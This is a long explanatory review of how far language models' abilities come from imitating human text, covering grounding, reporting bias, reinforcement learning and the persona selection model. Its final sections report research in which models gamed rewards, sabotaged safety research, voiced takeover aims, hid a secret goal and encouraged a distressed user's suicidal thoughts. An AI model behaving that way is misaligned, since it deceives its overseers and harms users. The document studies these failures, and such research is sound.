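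The remaining disagreement is about what counts as understanding, which no test score can settle. *Language writ large* holds that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, which lets people connect words to the things they refer to. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* replies that if a grounded and an ungrounded model of the same concepts show no measurable difference, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters. The imitation argument is about what models do, so only measurable differences could weaken it.

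### Sight, touch and skill

In their essay *AI and the Limits of Language* (2022), the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun attribute the limits of language models more to language than to the models. A sentence describes a situation in a few words, and the reader fills in the rest from a lifetime of seeing and handling things. Browning and LeCun argue that a system that learns only from text will always have a shallow understanding, however much text it is trained on.

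If they are right, models should be good at the parts of meaning that people learn mostly through talk and poor at the parts they learn through the body. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, found roughly this pattern. They used people's ratings of 4,442 English words, such as how pleasant "flower" is, how easy it is to imagine, and how much people experience it through each sense or part of the body. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same instructions and measured the correlation between the models' ratings and the human ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

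The median correlation was 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4 on emotion, imagery and other qualities that depend less on the body. It was only 0.35 and 0.57 on the senses and movement. Both models scored above 0.9 on whether a word stands for something good or bad, but only 0.38 and 0.58 on how much it involves the feet and legs.

GPT-4's ratings for touch, taste, sight and the hands agreed with an individual person's about as well as two people's ratings agree with each other, but its ratings for hearing and smell did not. The later version of the study, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), gives the overall result in its title.

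These experiments test whether a model knows how people rate words, but not whether it uses that knowledge. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) comes closer to testing whether models use it. It repeats two experiments in which psychologists asked people what comes to mind for abstract words. People tend to mention sensations, feelings and social situations. Across 21 models, the answers differed greatly and consistently from people's. Yet Google's Gemma models had internal features related to the senses and social life.

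So at least some of the missing knowledge may be in the models even if it doesn't appear in what they write by default. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* mentions a related finding by Wu and colleagues that further training on some of the human ratings can substantially improve a model's own ratings. Neither result shows that a model could learn from text what a rose smells like, but everyday common sense mostly requires knowing that roses have a smell and that people like it.

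*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) cites research showing that people born blind use descriptions and inference to learn a fair amount about how things look, although in one study blind participants had serious trouble sorting animals by colour. They also have touch and hearing, which a text-only model lacks.

Skills are harder still to put into words. Someone who rides a bicycle can't say how she keeps her balance, and cycling manuals don't record the small movements of the handlebars. Browning and LeCun's objection is strong here, because a robot that had learned only from text would lack such skills. But people also exercise many skills in writing. A good customer-service clerk may not know how she calms angry people down, but each email in which she does it is a complete example. A model that learns to predict her emails doesn't need her to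 explain the skill, just as the cloned driver didn't need a theory of steering. The objection therefore applies more to physical common sense than to social common sense.

### What pictures add

Browning and LeCun's argument suggests that models should also learn from images. The evidence that this helps is mixed. Xu and colleagues noticed that GPT-4, which learned from images as well as text, improved on GPT-3.5 most in the ratings closely related to vision. For vision, the correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.27 to 0.76. Hong Kong Polytechnic University, where several of them work, reports that in the later study GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were also closer to people than the text-only GPT-3.5 and PaLM. But developers change many things between models, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the effect of the images.

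A comparison in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) points the other way. It compares GPT-4 with GPT-4o, a similar model with more training on other kinds of input. GPT-4's visual ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with people's, about as high as people's correlation with one another, while GPT-4o's had a correlation of 0.44. GPT-4 is the visual model in one study and the less visual model in the other, so it is hard to attribute the difference in either to images. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* also reports that models with image training did no better than their text-only counterparts at telling sensory contrasts apart, and all of them scored between 50 and 70 per cent.

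Cui and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by applying one method to both text-only models and models trained on images and captions. They measured how much adding a colour to a sentence such as "There is a penguin" changes a model's representation of it, assuming that a plausible colour changes it less. A model trained on images and captions ranked colours better than text-only models ten times its size. It was only slightly better on shape, and the best text-only model matched it on material.

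People also leave out the obvious when they caption pictures. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that only about 0.1 per cent of the captions in LAION, a collection of billions of images from the web, describe where things are in relation to each other. Models trained on it did little better than chance at identifying whether one object was on, under, left or right of another, and larger models or more images didn't help.

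Kamath and colleagues then asked people to describe a hundred photographs. With ordinary instructions, people mentioned what was absent from the picture in 2 per cent of captions and what came before or after in 2 per cent. When the instructions asked for such details, the figures rose to 52 and 44 per cent. The writers evidently had this knowledge but saw no reason to mention it. Some commercial models from 2024 already answered the questions about position almost perfectly, but their developers haven't published enough about the training data to explain why. The best of these models was right only 65 per cent of the time about what a picture did not show, a task people found trivial.

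### Whose life does the text record?

Reporting bias also affects which people and behaviour a model can learn about from text. Gordon and Van Durme expect the bias to differ between kinds of writing, so a model trained mostly on novels and newspapers will have read about far more crises than uneventful days. For example, *language bias and black sheep* describes an attempt to learn which actions are harmful by looking at who performs them. Firefighters were listed as people who do good, but the news mostly reported the bad things they did, because a bad firefighter makes a better story. A model that imitates text about firefighters could learn the same distorted view of them unless it takes into account that the text is news.

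Languages differ as well. The post gives the ratio of black to white sheep in text as 12 to 1 in German and 3 to 1 in French, while in Korean white sheep are more common. A second language can therefore correct the first, but only where its speakers write about different things. Kamath and colleagues found that adding translated captions from other languages to an image model's training data made it worse at position, counting and time, and only slightly better at negation. People apparently seldom write that a cat is to the left of a dog, whatever language they speak.

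The larger imbalance in the text is between countries. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) cites Atari and colleagues for the point that internet text tends to reflect the biases of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari and colleagues compared language models' answers to psychological tests with data from many countries. The models' answers were most like those of people from WEIRD societies, and the resemblance fell quickly with cultural distance from those societies.

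The "human-like" common sense of language models may be that of a fairly small part of humanity. This probably matters little for physical common sense, such as knowing that dropped glasses break, because it is the same everywhere. It matters much more for social and moral common sense, such as how directly to refuse an invitation or what a grown son owes his parents. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* notes that poorer access to education, healthcare and democratic freedoms shapes the experience and values of people in some countries. People with little schooling also write less, so what a model learns about them will often come from outsiders' descriptions.

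In principle, inferring who wrote a text could reduce the problem, because a model that can distinguish a grandmother in rural Kenya from a student in California can predict different words for each. But it can only do this well if it was trained on enough text by people like the grandmother. All the experiments Andreas describes used English, and he expects models to be worse at inferring a writer's beliefs and aims, or unable to do it at all, in languages with less text.

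## How much of a current model's ability comes from imitation?

Human text may hold most of what a model needs to act sensibly, but the assistants people use have also gone through post-training, which could account for some of their ability. Byrnes thinks it accounts for very little. In *Foom & Doom 2* he imagines a model producing one step of a skilful plan and asks why it produced that step. For today's language models, he attributes 99 per cent of the answer to the fact that people would write the same thing in similar circumstances, and the other 1 per cent to post-training.

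### Counting in bits

Byrnes gets to this estimate from his example of the difficult proof, and he measures progress in "bits of optimization". One bit is a doubling of the chance of success, so a stage of training that raises the chance from p to q contributes log₂(q/p) bits:

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Improvement | Bits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 10^47-fold | 156.1 | 95% |
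| RLHF | 1% | 10-fold | 3.3 | 2% |
| RLVR | 30% | 30-fold | 4.9 | 3% |

The shares depend heavily on the starting figure of 1 in 10^50. An untrained model picks its tokens more or less at random, so with 100,000 to choose from, it has a 1 in 10^50 chance of producing one particular text of ten tokens. A difficult proof is far longer than that, so the figure is probably much too high, even though many different proofs would be correct. If the starting figure is 1 in 10^248, the chance of producing one particular text of about fifty tokens, pretraining's share reaches 99 per cent.

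This makes Byrnes's number defensible but less interesting, because many of the bits go on spelling, grammar and the layout of a proof, which a model masters long before it can do difficult mathematics. If the count starts instead from a model that writes fluent mathematical English and produces a correct proof once in a billion attempts, reaching a success rate of 0.1 per cent takes 20 bits, and pretraining's share falls to 71 per cent. Measured in percentage points, post-training supplies 29.9 of the final 30, because it multiplies the success rate by 300.

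The stages also depend on each other, which a division into shares can't show. RLVR commonly uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts at a problem and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. As *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, when every attempt in the group fails, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing. In Byrnes's example, a group of eight attempts has a 0.8 per cent chance of containing a correct proof after pretraining and a 7.7 per cent chance after RLHF. Before pretraining the chance is practically zero, so the later 300-fold gain could never begin.

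Byrnes cites measurements of RLVR's effect from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), but he isn't sure how much to trust them.

### Reinforcement as reweighting

Byrnes describes post-training as favouring some of the behaviour patterns that a model learned in pretraining over others, rather than developing new ones. The mathematics of RLHF gives this some support. Developers often train the model to maximise its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. The penalty is β · D(p_new‖p_old), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the soup example and β sets how strict the penalty is. The probabilities that maximise this are:

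p_new(y) = p_old(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here y is a whole answer, r(y) is its reward, and Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. (With natural logarithms, the quantity to maximise equals β ln Z minus β times the divergence between p_new and the right-hand side. A divergence is never negative, so the best choice is to make the two equal.)

Suppose a correct proof earns a reward of 1, anything else earns 0, and β is 0.27. The formula multiplies the weight of every correct proof by e^(1/0.27), or about 41, and leaves all other weights unchanged. A model that started with a 1 per cent chance of success ends with a 29 per cent chance. If one correct proof was twice as likely as another, it still is. No answer can become more than about 41 times as probable as it was, so the new model will still almost never write an answer that the old model had practically no chance of writing.

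The strength of this conclusion depends on β, the penalty's coefficient. Yue and colleagues set it to 0.001 when they tried a penalty in one of their RLVR runs. Taken at face value, the formula then allows an answer to become e^1000 (about 10^434) times as probable, far more than needed to raise a proof from 1 in 10^50 to near certainty. They dropped the penalty in their main comparison of algorithms, as some earlier projects had done. Without a penalty, the best possible model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, however rare they were before.

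The formula is therefore a good reason to regard RLHF with a strict penalty as reweighting, but it supports almost no conclusions about RLVR without one. A model trained without the penalty may still stay close to its base because it learns only from its own attempts and training stops long before the optimum, but researchers have to measure whether it does.

### Giving the base model more attempts

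Yue and colleagues reasoned that if reinforcement learning teaches new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that its base model can't solve in any reasonable number of attempts. On mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, they compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeded.

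The trained models were clearly better with a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than the trained version at 128 attempts. In one run, training raised single-attempt success on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, but reduced the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

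Reinforcement learning can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5 per cent of its attempts, and reinforcement learning raises the first to 60 per cent but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate rises from 5 to 30 per cent, but over 128 attempts the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only one. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern in their data, where training increased both the number of problems solved on nearly every attempt and the number never solved.

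A model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem through bad reasoning, especially over hundreds of attempts. The researchers therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25, and the trained model for 23 out of 25. Results on programming tests, which are nearly impossible to pass by guessing, followed the same trend.

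Their strongest claim, that the reasoning of the trained models already exists in the base models, has weaker support. It relies partly on a check of the probability the base model assigns to the trained model's answers, which covered two problems with sixteen answers each. The training was also modest. A rise from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent is 0.7 bits, against the 4.9 bits that Byrnes assigns to RLVR, though the comparison is rough because the first figure is an average over many problems and the second concerns a single hard one. Even if fairly weak training adds no new abilities, stronger training might, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether more RLVR would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do.

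One of their results also fits badly with the reweighting formula. A penalty for diverging from the base model should preserve its variety, but the run with the penalty did much worse than the run without it when given 128 attempts, and about the same when given one.

### Better answers without more training

A model that needs hundreds of attempts is much less useful when nobody can tell which one is right. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to improve a model's answers on a single attempt, as reinforcement learning does, but without training the model or checking its answers. They sampled answers in proportion to p(y)^4, where p(y) is the base model's probability for the whole answer, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely.

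Sharpening each token separately gives a different result from sharpening whole answers. Suppose an answer can open in two ways. The first opening has a probability of 40 per cent and only one continuation. The second has a probability of 60 per cent, split evenly between two continuations, so the most probable whole answer starts with the first opening. With the same power, token-by-token sharpening picks the first opening 16 per cent of the time, while sharpening whole answers picks it 61 per cent of the time. To approximate whole-answer sharpening, Karan and Du's software repeatedly cuts an answer at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and uses the model's probabilities to decide which version to keep.

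For one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they report these scores:

| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Token-by-token sharpening | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Whole-answer sharpening | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

The simplest kind of sharpening, which takes no extra computation, also achieved two thirds of the gain that reinforcement learning gives in mathematics. The full method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, but *Power-SMC* (2026) reports a version that is 7 to 40 times faster and does as well or better in 13 of 16 comparisons.

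Karan and Du's widest margins over reinforcement learning are less impressive than they look, because they come from Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. That model's programming score fell from 21.3 to 13.4 per cent after reinforcement learning on mathematics, so the trained version was easy to beat. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct had also already gone through instruction training, so it isn't strictly a base model.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that the same sampling method, whole-answer sharpening, brought no consistent improvement on 120 harder problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The base model, with 4 billion parameters, solved 10.0 per cent of them on a single attempt, and its reinforced version solved 19.3 per cent. On the easier MATH-500 set, sharpening recovered only 18 to 27 per cent of the gain from reinforcement in three pairs of models,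 whereas Karan and Du's figures for Qwen2.5-Math-7B work out at 87 per cent. Part of the difference is that Zhang and colleagues' base model already had some token-by-token sharpening switched on.

A base model's most probable answers are often better than its average ones, but on hard problems the most probable answer may be wrong. In those cases, reinforcement learning must supply some information that the base model's probabilities don't contain.

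### A small number of decisions

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the reinforced model has to contribute. The base model wrote the solution, but wherever the two models differed on the most likely next token, the software inserted the reinforced model's choice. These substitutions occurred at about 4 per cent of positions and recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain from reinforcement on the AIME problems.

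The reinforced model always began with "Alright", and making the base model start with that word alone recovered 35 per cent of the gain. But a rule that inserted "Wait", which the reinforced model often writes before checking its work, cut the base model's success from 10 to 4.5 per cent. In the successful solutions that Zhang and colleagues examined, three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording.

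In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result by changing a model's internal state instead of its words. They sorted the sentences in reinforced models' solutions into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step. For each kind, they found a direction that, when added to the base model's internal state, made it more likely to write such a step. The base model then wrote the solutions, and the reinforced model only determined when to add a direction and which one to add.

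Across four pairs of models and three sets of mathematics problems, the steered base models closed about 76 per cent of the gap, even though the software steered them at only 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. Steering towards a random kind of step closed only 20 to 28 per cent of the gap in the two pairs the researchers checked, and steering in a meaningless direction made the models perform worse.

There are two reasons for caution. First, Venhoff and colleagues found their directions by training them to predict the reinforced model's next words, so the directions may contain some of what reinforcement taught. Second, for the two largest model pairs, the method recovered around 90 per cent of the gap on school problems but only 49 to 60 per cent on harder ones.

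The title of their paper describes the difference well, but it doesn't settle how much of the ability to credit to imitation. A student who knows how to check her sums but never does will get many of them wrong. If a teacher gets her to check at the right moments, her marks will improve a lot, and we could say either that she gained an ability or that she started using one she already had. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the base model wrote 96 per cent of the tokens, but most of its improvement depended on the other 4 per cent.

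### Can reinforcement add something new?

Other researchers argue that longer or better-planned reinforcement learning gives a model abilities it didn't already have. Zhang and colleagues cite *ProRL* by Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), which claims that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the boundaries of a model's reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the same claim for training with a curriculum. It accepts Yue and colleagues' test and attributes their result to how RLVR learns. The model never solves the problems at the edge of its ability, so RLVR has no successful attempts at them to reinforce.

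Training on other problems could get around this. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each step right 25 per cent of the time. It will complete the whole solution about once in a million attempts, so reinforcement on this problem alone would almost never find a success. But shorter problems may use the same steps. If training on those raises the success rate of each step to 90 per cent, less than a fourfold increase, the model will complete the ten-step solution 35 per cent of the time, about 365,000 times as often as before.

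After reinforcement learning, a model tested on long problems shows a new ability, even though the individual steps are old abilities made more reliable. Both descriptions of the change are accurate, which explains some of the disagreement in this literature. For the same reason, Yue and colleagues' results don't establish a permanent limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve.

With 256 attempts, Zhang and colleagues' mixed system solved 67.5 per cent of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4 per cent for the reinforced model and 61.6 per cent for the base model. The reinforced model's choices were therefore more useful than its own results over many attempts suggest. The mixed system also gave more varied answers than the reinforced model, but Zhang and colleagues did not establish that this caused its higher score. Its lead over the base model could be due to chance, and they say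 their findings don't establish that reinforcement creates new lines of reasoning.

The same difficulty arises when a model proves a theorem that nobody has proved before. The proof isn't in the training text, but each step may be one a mathematician would plausibly write. If the model writes the proof only once in a million attempts, a system that makes a million attempts and checks them all with software will probably find it. To learn what reinforcement learning contributed, researchers would have to give the base model the same number of attempts and the same checker.

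### A changing mix of training

The three papers Byrnes cites for his claim date from 2025 and study fairly small models. A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* objected that reinforcement is a growing part of language model training, so such papers may not stay relevant for long. Byrnes had already considered this growth in *Foom & Doom 2*, where he accepts that RLVR uses substantial computing power. He thinks most of it goes into generating attempts, with relatively few changes to the model's weights, but adds that his rule of thumb might stop being true if RLVR grows enough.

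Computing power is a poor measure of how much a model learns. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with reinforcement learning wrote about 6,500 tokens per AIME solution. Marking the final answer right or wrong gives the model at most one bit of information. In pretraining, a textbook passage of the same length gives the model a prediction to correct at each of its 6,500 tokens. A developer could therefore use as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining and still get most of the model's knowledge from text. But that one bit records whether the answer was right, which next-token prediction never measures directly, so it may matter far more for success than its size suggests.

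Developers now also train models on examples they pay experts to write. These examples fit Byrnes's account, since people wrote them, and they could reduce reporting bias. In a study of photograph captions, Kamath and colleagues found that people, when asked, mention far more of what they normally leave out.

Text that models write is harder to classify. In distillation, a student model learns to predict solutions written out by a stronger teacher model. Venhoff and colleagues ran their steering test on four students of DeepSeek-R1, a model that owes much of its skill to RLVR. On MATH500, distillation raised the score of one 32-billion-parameter base model from 61.0 to 97.5 per cent, while steering raised it only to 66.4. On average, steering closed 11 per cent of the gap between the base and distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that distillation teaches new kinds of reasoning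 step, though they acknowledge that their method may work less well on distilled models. Yue and colleagues also found that a distilled model beat its base model at every number of attempts.

These results support Byrnes's view that imitation is a powerful way to acquire abilities. But the model being imitated had itself learned partly from reinforcement, which a simple count by training stage would miss. For example, one of Yue and colleagues' programming comparisons started from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so anything that model had picked up from DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning counted as part of its starting ability.

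Filtering further blurs the line between imitation and reinforcement. Suppose developers have a model write thousands of solutions, keep only the ones that a program accepts, and train the model on those with ordinary next-token prediction. A model that learns this text perfectly gives each accepted answer its old probability divided by the total old probability of all accepted answers, and gives every other answer zero. Reinforcement leads to the same model, according to the reweighting formula, as β shrinks towards zero.

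Model-written text counts as imitation of people only to the extent that the model behaved as people do when it wrote the text. A paraphrase of an encyclopedia article passes on what people wrote, with some errors. A proof that a model found by trial and error passes on what a checker selected, even if most of its sentences look human. Byrnes's warning is about the second kind of influence, so it would still apply if a developer moved that influence from the reinforcement stage into the training text.

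Pretraining probably accounts for a larger share of everyday common sense than these experiments suggest, because they all concern tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. No program can check in the same way whether a letter of condolence is tactful or whether a guest has stayed too long, so models can learn little about such things directly from RLVR. RLVR may still affect how a model behaves, and RLHF rewards tact whenever the people comparing answers prefer it.

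## Why does a trained assistant still behave like a person?

Post-training turns a model that will continue any text into an assistant that answers questions, and it could easily have removed the model's human-like manner. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah offer an explanation of why it doesn't. They think that a model learns in pretraining to simulate a great many characters, or personas, and that post-training then selects one of these and refines it.

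### One character among many

Marks and colleagues had the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a story about two former coworkers. Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, and David, who wants the job himself, gives her a lukewarm reference. Writing this requires keeping track of what each character knows and wants.

The same skill is enough to produce a crude assistant. If the text is a dialogue between a user and a character labelled "Assistant", a base model continues with what such a character would probably say. Askell and colleagues (2021) placed fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, which made a helpful reply the likely continuation. Post-training makes such replies likely without the sample conversations. According to Marks and colleagues, post-training changes the character's knowledge, humour and preferences, but the network still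 simulates a character.

They do not claim that this idea is original. Earlier statements they cite include Andreas's account of models that infer a writer's beliefs, janus's simulators, and works by Shanahan and colleagues (2023), nostalgebraist (2025) and Byrnes (2024). They aimed to name the idea and collect the evidence for it.

### Which human traits do developers train for?

Anthropic trains Claude to be conversational, warm and of good character, so these traits don't show that an assistant is human-like by default. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* acknowledges this but claims that human-like behaviour is the default anyway. Anthropic says it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that isn't human-like.

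Traits that no developer would want are better evidence. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it explained what sugar had done for "our ancestors" and how "our bodies" still respond to it. A Claude model running vending machines promised to hand over a customer's order itself and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did.

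It is hard to see why anyone would reward an assistant for claiming to wear a blazer. The phrase "our ancestors" is a less clear case, because people who compare answers may like a friendly explanation in which the writer includes itself, and RLHF would then encourage the phrase even if nobody planned it. Marks and colleagues say only that they aren't aware of anything in Claude's post-training that would directly encourage emotional language, and outsiders can't check this. Pretraining text also now contains conversations with earlier assistants, so a new model may have picked up some of its emotional language from them.

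Comparing assistants with their base models avoids part of this difficulty. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that a simple classifier could detect emotion from a base model's internal state as accurately as from that of its post-trained version. Post-training rearranged these representations but didn't create them. However, this result only concerns what a model can represent, and a model that represents panic doesn't necessarily express it.

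The default character isn't always human. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that post-training would have encouraged this goal, which is a cliché of writing about AI takeover. Since people wrote the cliché, the model was still imitating human text, though not how people act.

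### What insecure code teaches

Betley and colleagues (2025) found surprising evidence by accident when they trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security holes. The resulting model also advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

On the persona selection model, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose there are only three candidates, and that the model treats each example as a good statistician would. In the following table, all the starting figures are invented:

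| The Assistant is | Before training | Chance of adding a hole unasked | After one example | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 90% | 1% | 27% | 1% |
| Careless | 9% | 20% | 55% | 49% |
| Malicious | 1% | 60% | 18% | 49% |

Each example multiplies a candidate's probability by the chance that the candidate would have written it, and the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 100 per cent. If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security, all three candidates would have written it, so the example would not have changed their probabilities.

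Experiments support this. When Wichers and colleagues and Tan and colleagues (both 2025) added an explicit request for insecure code to the training prompts, a method known as inoculation prompting, the trained model no longer became broadly misaligned. Anthropic had a similar result with reward hacking. A Claude model trained to cheat on coding tasks sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination, but not if the training prompts had asked it to cheat. The cheating was much the same in both cases, so it can't have simply damaged the model.

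Marks and colleagues also describe a harmless example, in which a model learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states. A person who uses such names is more likely to be writing in the nineteenth century, when that was true.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning as well. When they rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for incorrect answers, it became misaligned on unrelated questions. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned another character, such as a "bad boy persona". Because a reward carries so little information, Wang and colleagues suspect that training drew on something already in the model. They also found emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the loss of safety training can't be the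 whole explanation.

The statistical account is only approximate. After 6,000 examples, a perfect statistician would have almost no doubt about which candidate was right, yet misaligned models still answer most questions normally. Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strict version of the account too strong.

A more serious objection is that the theory could have explained the opposite result. Careless programmers write most insecure code, so if Betley and colleagues' model had merely become careless, that would have seemed to confirm the theory too. The table partly answers this. If careless people left security holes as often as malicious ones, further examples would raise the probability of malice from 1 per cent to about 10 per cent at most. The theory therefore predicts some increase in malice, but the size of the increase depends largely on figures that nobody has measured.

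Inoculation prompting may also be less effective than it looks. According to a podcast summary by Qureshi, Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, reports that prompts with an innocent explanation made models appear almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but that certain other prompts often brought the misalignment back. A model might well behave this way if it can simulate several characters and the prompt determines which one appears.

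### Characters inside the model

Wang and colleagues also looked for the misaligned character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they took the thousand whose activity had risen most after training on bad answers. They then added each of these to the original model's internal state and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

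The strongest of the ten features responds mostly to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour. Several of the other features relate to sarcasm.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on four openly available models. Training on bad medical, legal or security advice made 17 to 35 per cent of the models' answers misaligned. Adding a single feature to one model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, raised the figure to 62 per cent. Features drawn at random from those that had changed most had almost no effect. But only a fifth of the features the researchers had selected for their apparent meaning had the expected effect,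 so a feature's description is a poor guide to what it does.

Using a simpler method, Chen and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's internal state under a prompt to be evil and under a prompt to be kind, then subtracted the second from the first. The difference is a "persona vector", and adding it to the model's internal state makes the model behave more like the evil character. They found such vectors for several traits, including flattery and a tendency to invent facts. Marks and colleagues stress that prompts and training move a model along the same vectors. In that respect, training on bad examples has the same kind of effect as telling the model to play a different part.

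In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models answer 240 questions in the role of each of 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost. They averaged each model's internal states for each character and calculated the directions in which these averages differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters to reviewers and consultants, and each character's position along it was very similar across models (correlations above 0.92).

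On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme characters, the default Assistant was 0.03 from one end, next to the consultants. When Lu and colleagues shifted the models' internal states slightly toward the other end, the models became more likely to take on another identity completely. A stronger shift often made them write in a mystical style.

Of the three models, only Gemma 2 27B had a publicly available base model. Lu and colleagues ran that base model on answers the post-trained version had written, and found nearly identical main directions in both. The base model therefore distinguishes these characters when it reads them, though it may not be able to play them equally well. In base models, the direction mainly promotes helpful kinds of people, such as consultants and coaches.

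Post-training seems to hold a model in the assistant role only loosely. In one long conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from that role and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping its internal state within the normal range reduced the problem.

These experiments may make the theory look stronger than it is. Marks and colleagues point out that features inherited from pretraining could be the easiest to interpret, in which case researchers would keep finding them even if other features produced most of the assistant's behaviour. Some features appear only after post-training. Minder and colleagues (2025) put them at under 1 per cent, but a count like this could miss new features if they are harder to interpret.

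### What the training text says about AI

If the Assistant is a character, a model should also be able to learn about it from description. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

An assistant's character might therefore depend on what people have written about AI, including films such as *The Terminator*. To test this, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They changed only the text about AI. For two of the models, about 1 per cent of the training text consisted of documents, written by other models, in which AI systems behaved badly or well. Each model then had to say which of two actions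 an AI assistant would take. In one question, for example, the assistant could make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
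| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The model trained on ordinary text scored 45 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, so its score is weak evidence of bad character. The result for well-behaved AI is much more convincing. It holds for questions with no matching documents, so the model can't merely have memorised the answers.

All four models then had the same post-training. With a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also chose it less often than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to remove. Marks and colleagues cite their paper as showing that descriptions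 of bad AI make the finished assistant worse. The main comparison doesn't support that, though Tice and colleagues do report that other ways of adding such documents had a lasting bad effect.

### Other explanations of the same results

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that no evil persona is needed to explain emergent misalignment. They took models that had already had ordinary post-training and measured, before the harmful training, how close each of 822 questions was to the harmful examples in the model's internal state. The closer a question was, the more evil the answer after training. The correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and training data, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. (It describes averages over groups of up to twenty questions, so it is probably weaker for single questions.)

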